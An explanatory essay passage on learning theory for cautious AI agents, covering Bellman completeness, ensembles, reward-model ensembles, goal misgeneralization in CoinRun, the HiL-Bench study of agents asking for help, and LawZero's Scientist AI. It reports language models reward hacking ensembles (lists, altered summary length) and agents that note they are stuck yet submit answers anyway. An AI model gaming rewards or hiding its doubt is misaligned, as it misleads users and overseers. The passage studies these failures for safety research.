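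Du and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a result of this kind for agents that take H actions in a row. Even if a linear function of d features approximates the value of every policy with a uniform error on the order of √(H/d), the number of attempts the agent needs may grow exponentially with H. With 50 two-way choices, that could mean 2⁵⁰ attempts, about a million billion. The same assumptions allow efficient learning when someone else supplies data from a fixed distribution, because the learner then needs only a small average error, such as the error from predicting that every combination is safe in the boiler example.

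Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give a more favourable reading, in which the agent can learn efficiently if it settles for a less accurate answer. In the simplest case, without noise, a standard result in experimental design lets the agent test at most d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen actions and estimate the value of every action to within (1 + √d) times the approximation error. With 100 features and an approximation error of 0.001, it tests at most 5,050 actions and is off by at most 0.011, however many actions there are. For the boiler, the same formula gives an error of about 7.6, which is useless for a risk between 0 and 1. Good features therefore help, but their error has to be small compared with 1/√d, and adding features without reducing the error makes that harder.

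### When a larger class makes learning harder

Adding hypotheses can't make realizability false, but it can break Bellman completeness, a property that many reinforcement learning proofs need. These proofs concern agents that learn values directly, without a model of the environment. The agent first guesses the value of each situation. It then computes a target for each one by adding the immediate reward to the guessed value of the next situation, and looks for the function in its class that best fits the targets. A class is Bellman complete if the targets form a function in the class whichever function in it the agent starts from.

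Suppose a repair has three steps and the trainee earns a reward of 1 after the last. If later rewards count in full, the true values of the three steps are (1, 1, 1). A class containing only this value function is Bellman complete, because the Bellman targets computed from it are also (1, 1, 1).

If the class also contains the wrong function (0, 0, 0.5) and the agent starts from it, the agent's targets are (0, 0.5, 1), which aren't in the class. The squared distance from these targets is 0.5 to the wrong function and 1.25 to the true function, so the agent picks the wrong function again every time, even though the true function is in its class.

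Adding two more functions, (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1), makes the class complete again, and the agent reaches the truth in three rounds. A network flexible enough to fit every possible set of targets would also be complete, but enlarging a network without reaching that point doesn't necessarily make it safer. The pessimistic agent avoids this particular problem because it plans with whole models of the world, although practical agents often learn values instead.

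### When the training data is the prior

The hypothesis class of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, can also be thought of as the set of processes that generated its training data. A transformer learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Suppose a designer repeatedly draws a process ν with probability w(ν), generates a sequence from it, and trains the network to minimize its log-loss. The Bayesian prediction ξ, with w as the prior, has the lowest possible average loss. So a network that learned its task perfectly would predict as if it were updating a posterior over the training processes, even though its weights stay fixed after training.

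On this view, the hypotheses are the processes that generated the training data, not settings of the network's weights. Realizability means that the deployment process is one of those training processes. If it isn't, the hypotheses are misspecified, and making the network larger doesn't fix that.

For example, suppose a designer trains a transformer on sequences from the 70% and 30% coins, then gives it a fair coin. When there have been four more heads than tails, the ideal network predicts heads with probability 0.687, just as a Bayesian would. Extra capacity only brings a network closer to this wrong prediction. Adding sequences from fair coins to the training data would fix the error.

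A real network may not even make the Bayesian mistake. Only about one in 77,000 training sequences of 100 flips would contain exactly 50 heads, so training barely constrains the network's prediction after such a sequence. *BayesFlow 2* warns of the same problem in networks trained on simulated data.

On this view, the designer generates the training data, so they know the prior exactly and can test the network on as many simulated worlds as their computing budget allows. A prior over weights doesn't offer these advantages. One proposal is to train a predictor on artificial environments drawn from a prior that favours simple programs. The predictor would receive a small reward for an accurate prediction, nothing for asking the user, and a large penalty for greatly overestimating the probability of any outcome. Under realizability, the network couldn't distinguish training from deployment,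 so its record in simulation would be evidence about its safety.

Critics doubt that training on such generic data could produce a useful system. A competitive system would probably also need real text, and it could learn from that text the date and much else about whether it was still in training. Defenders reply that modern networks learn inefficiently from real data, and that huge amounts of simulated data might teach them to learn better.

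Testing also can't remove the dependence on prior weight. If a network gets through a million simulated lifetimes without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate, averaged over all the simulated worlds, is below about three in a million. But if worlds like the real one make up only a share w of the simulated worlds, the failure rate in the real one could be as high as the average rate divided by w. If that share were one in a million, a perfect record over a million lifetimes would put no limit on the failure rate in the real world.

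## Do neural agents that ask for help behave as the theorems promise?

Neural agents usually do better when they can ask for help, but experiments have barely tested the theorems' main guarantee, that disasters the mentor would avoid will stay very unlikely. Real agents differ from the idealized ones in three ways. The truth may be missing from the hypothesis class. Even when it's included, the agent can only approximate the posterior. Designers also usually replace the top set, which may contain thousands of hypotheses, with an ensemble of a few trained networks.

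### A few networks instead of a top set

A designer typically builds an ensemble by training several networks on the same data, each from different random weights. Each network is one plausible explanation of the data. If the networks disagree about a new situation, the agent asks for help or uses the most cautious estimate.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) applied this to imitation learning. *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains that the rule lets the learner act only if its networks' proposed actions vary little and their average is close to the expert's action. This was safer and learned better than other versions of DAgger in two simulated problems, balancing a pendulum and controlling a running robot. But it doesn't save the expert's time, because the expert has to supply an action at every step. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the handover on novelty and risk, and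 accounts for a limit on human help.

Even hundreds of samples from a posterior can miss an improbable hypothesis that a top set would include, and an ensemble has only a handful of members. If hypotheses that predict a danger hold 1% of the posterior, five independent draws would include one only about 5% of the time. Ordinary training searches for networks that fit the data well instead of sampling from the posterior.

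The members can also share a mistake, because they learn from the same data and usually have the same architecture. Five heating engineers who studied the same textbook may all overlook the same fault, and our trainee would learn little by asking all five.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared mistakes matter. If J networks have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as this many independent networks would:

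J / [1 + (J − 1) · ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, five networks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more networks can't raise this number above two.

As with the trainee's explanations, disagreement among the networks can't reveal the part of the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that identifying it requires an outside measurement or a further assumption in addition to the networks' scores. But independent noise in the outside measurement looks exactly like an error that all the networks share. Two measurements with independent errors would solve this, for example an exact automatic check and a separate judge.

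### Reward models that agree on the wrong answer

Developers use reward models, networks trained on people's preferences, to score a language model's answers. The language model is reward hacking when it finds answers that score well without being good. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this, since a bad answer would have to get high scores from several networks at once.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks on general text from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task. On data similar to their training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But on both summarization and dialogue, when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they picked different ones more than half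 the time.

Ensembles of five did help. In one summarization test, the language model generated several summaries and a reward model chose among them. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model:

| What chose the summary | How often the chosen summary won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
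| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

These figures come from averaging the five scores. Using the lowest score, the closest equivalent to pessimism, did worse overall than the alternatives, although the differences between methods were generally small.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models to maximize the ensemble's score and found five reward hacks that all the members scored highly. For example, about 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the language model's answers after training. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. Training for high scores tends to move a language model far from the training data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

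Some network in the class may have had the right preferences. Lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, so a network that didn't favour lists might have fitted the data just as well. If so, an exact posterior would have included some dissenting networks that the ensemble missed, but the experiment can't settle the question.

Adding members has limited value when a language model searches hard for mistakes. If it generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score, Afrin and Shihab bound how much that score overstates the answer's quality on average. When the errors are normal and have no constant bias, the bound is

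√(2 · v · ln K),

where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. Suppose each network's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.5. For K = 64, the bound is 2.9 with one network, 2.2 with five, and still 2.0 with infinitely many.

Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more varied or have them use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their weights, and methods that average the weights of several networks into one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward estimate across an ensemble, much as a pessimistic agent would. None of these methods removes an error that every member shares.

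*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead bases pessimism on novelty. In the technique that inspired it, a network learns to predict the outputs of a second, fixed random network on familiar inputs, and a large prediction error indicates that an input is unfamiliar. Penalizing novelty could lower the score of a strange answer even when every reward model rates it highly. The proof that the method improves on ordinary selection covers only a deliberately simplified model. Like other similarity rules, the method protects against danger only if dangerous inputs look unfamiliar.

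### Asking after the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the wall.

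The researchers let this agent ask a second agent, which they had trained on levels with the coin in varying places. They tested several rules for when to ask, on 1,000 levels each, and compared the results at equal rates of asking:

- Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. All of them beat never asking, and they performed about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.
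- An anomaly detector that looked at the raw image did slightly better. One that looked at the agent's internal features did better still, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin being in an unusual place.
- Asking at random beat all five uncertainty rules and about equalled the better anomaly detector, probably because some of the requests came early enough to help.

To see how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels. With the rule that used the image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, because the rule had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers suspect that the internal features don't represent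 the coin at all, in which case no rule based on them could detect that it had moved.

The hypothesis class probably wasn't the problem here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere, so networks of this kind can represent the right goal. But on every original training level, "reach the wall" and "collect the coin" predicted the same rewards, so an exact Bayesian would have left their prior odds unchanged. A cautious agent with both in its top set would have noticed the conflict as soon as it saw a coin in the middle. Ordinary training instead produced a single network that headed for the wall.

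Trinh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, but it might not have fixed this, since several networks trained on the same levels could all learn to run right and then agree at the coin.

### No asking rule wins everywhere

CoinRun is only one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control across 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, the agent trains without any contact with the expert and is then tested under changed conditions. The score is the reward minus a penalty for using the expert's time, averaged over a range of penalties.

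No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, so a rule that works in one may not be the right choice for another. Asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, rules based on the agent's confidence in its actions clearly beat the anomaly detector, the opposite of the CoinRun result.

The methods also performed much worse than a rule trained with access to the expert and the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues checked whether the problem was in generating candidate rules or in choosing among them. Giving the methods a perfect way to choose helped little in most environments, but replacing their candidates with those of the specially trained rule helped substantially in 10 of the 19, so most of the simple rules weren't flexible enough. Rules that used the raw observations also did better than rules that used only the agent's internal features or action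 probabilities, which fits the explanation of the CoinRun failure.

The methods in the benchmark used confidence scores, anomaly detection and reinforcement learning, not disagreement within an ensemble. The results are therefore better evidence about how hard it is to recognize a need for help than about top sets.

### Language models that don't ask

Language-model agents can ask questions in words. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether they do so when they should. From each of 300 programming and database tasks, they removed or obscured three to five essential facts, such as how long a "quick" pit stop may last. The agent could recover a fact only by asking a specific question about it. Another language model played the role of the human helper and answered only questions that addressed one of these facts.

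The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

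The drop is large partly because an agent that misses a single gap fails the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%. The two GPT models tended to act confidently on a wrong belief, much as the trainee would if all her explanations shared the same mistake.

In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. None of the three gaps between theorem and system explains this. The idealized agents follow a fixed rule to ask for help when their doubt reaches a certain level, but a language model may recognize its doubt and still not ask.

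After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask for help, it asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

But this reward doesn't teach the caution the safety theorems require. When a task has four gaps, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of revealing a new gap. That threshold is sensible for a missing database definition, but a pessimistic agent may have to ask about a danger it considers far less likely, because the consequences would be irreversible.

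### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most ambitious plan to build something like the guardrail he and his colleagues analysed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed an AI that has no goals of its own, forms a Bayesian posterior over theories of the world, and uses that posterior to make predictions. This AI could serve as a guardrail for other AIs.

A neural network would have to approximate that posterior. According to Kucharský and colleagues, the posterior of a network trained on simulated data converges to the exact one as the number of simulations grows, provided that the network is flexible enough and its training score rewards accurate probabilities.

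*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments by Reuter and colleagues that test only the approximation. They trained transformers on statistical problems for which slower methods give a reliable posterior, then compared the transformers' results with that posterior. The results were often close, including when the test data differed from the training data.

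This is encouraging for ordinary predictions, but a guardrail also depends on improbable theories. One of Reuter and colleagues' measures is how well a classifier can distinguish samples of the network's posterior from samples of the reference posterior. If the network omitted a group of theories with a combined posterior of 0.001, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time, so the network would score almost perfectly. But a guardrail with a small α might need one of those theories to predict an accident.

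LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which mainly addresses whether the predictor could develop hidden goals. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training would never reward the system for the real-world effects of its answers, and would teach it to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". To cause serious harm, the system would then have to coordinate dishonest answers to many questions, which the training would penalize.

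LawZero states that this rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. A guardrail could approve a fatal action because none of its theories predicted the danger. Even a predictor without hidden goals could make this honest mistake.

By late 2026, LawZero's project had produced more theory than experimental evidence. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports new government funding (in Canadian dollars) that will go partly to computing infrastructure. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

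### What would test the guarantee?

The success of random asking shows why average scores can't establish safety. Suppose an agent asks for help on a random 10% of steps, and only one step in its life could cause a disaster. The agent has a 90% chance of facing that step alone. It can still rank near the top of a benchmark because it gets useful help on ordinary steps.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure directly, since even a perfect record on 1,000 CoinRun levels would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. The imitator's theorem is easier to test. It implies that the imitator will probably never take an action its mentor would never take, and researchers can make such actions common enough to count.

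They could reuse the travel agency's 531,441 models, which are few enough for exact inference. In each model, the mentor has a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 of answering "yes" to each of 12 kinds of question. Suppose the true mentor always answers "yes" to the first kind, so "no" is the forbidden answer. With a uniform prior and α = 10⁻⁸, the imitator should have at most a 0.53% chance of ever giving that answer itself.

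The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

| Version | True mentor in class? | What the imitator uses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | The exact top set |
| Missing truth | No | The exact top set |
| Approximate inference | Yes | A top set from a neural network's estimate of the posterior |
| Few models | Yes | Five models drawn from the exact posterior |
| Ensemble | Yes | Five networks trained on the mentor's answers |

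To remove the truth in a way that matters, they would delete every model that always answers "yes" to the first question. Each remaining model gives "no" a probability of at least 1/3, so the imitator would give that forbidden answer at least a third of the time when asked. Deleting only the true mentor would be a milder test, because the class would still contain models that answer the first question correctly and differ from the mentor elsewhere.

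The version with five models could still fail even with the true mentor in the class. Before the imitator has seen any answers to the first question, each model drawn has a 2/3 chance of not being one that always answers "yes", so all five will miss the danger about 13% of the time. The imitator may then answer "no" by itself, which the baseline would never do while the true mentor was in its top set.

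The trained ensemble could do better or worse than that. If all five networks initially treated an unfamiliar question as roughly a coin flip, they would make similar predictions and sometimes give the forbidden answer without asking for help. Comparing the ensemble with five random draws would show whether the failures came from the small number of models or from the way training had chosen them. Ordinary networks rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers would also need to count separately the failures caused by tiny nonzero probabilities.
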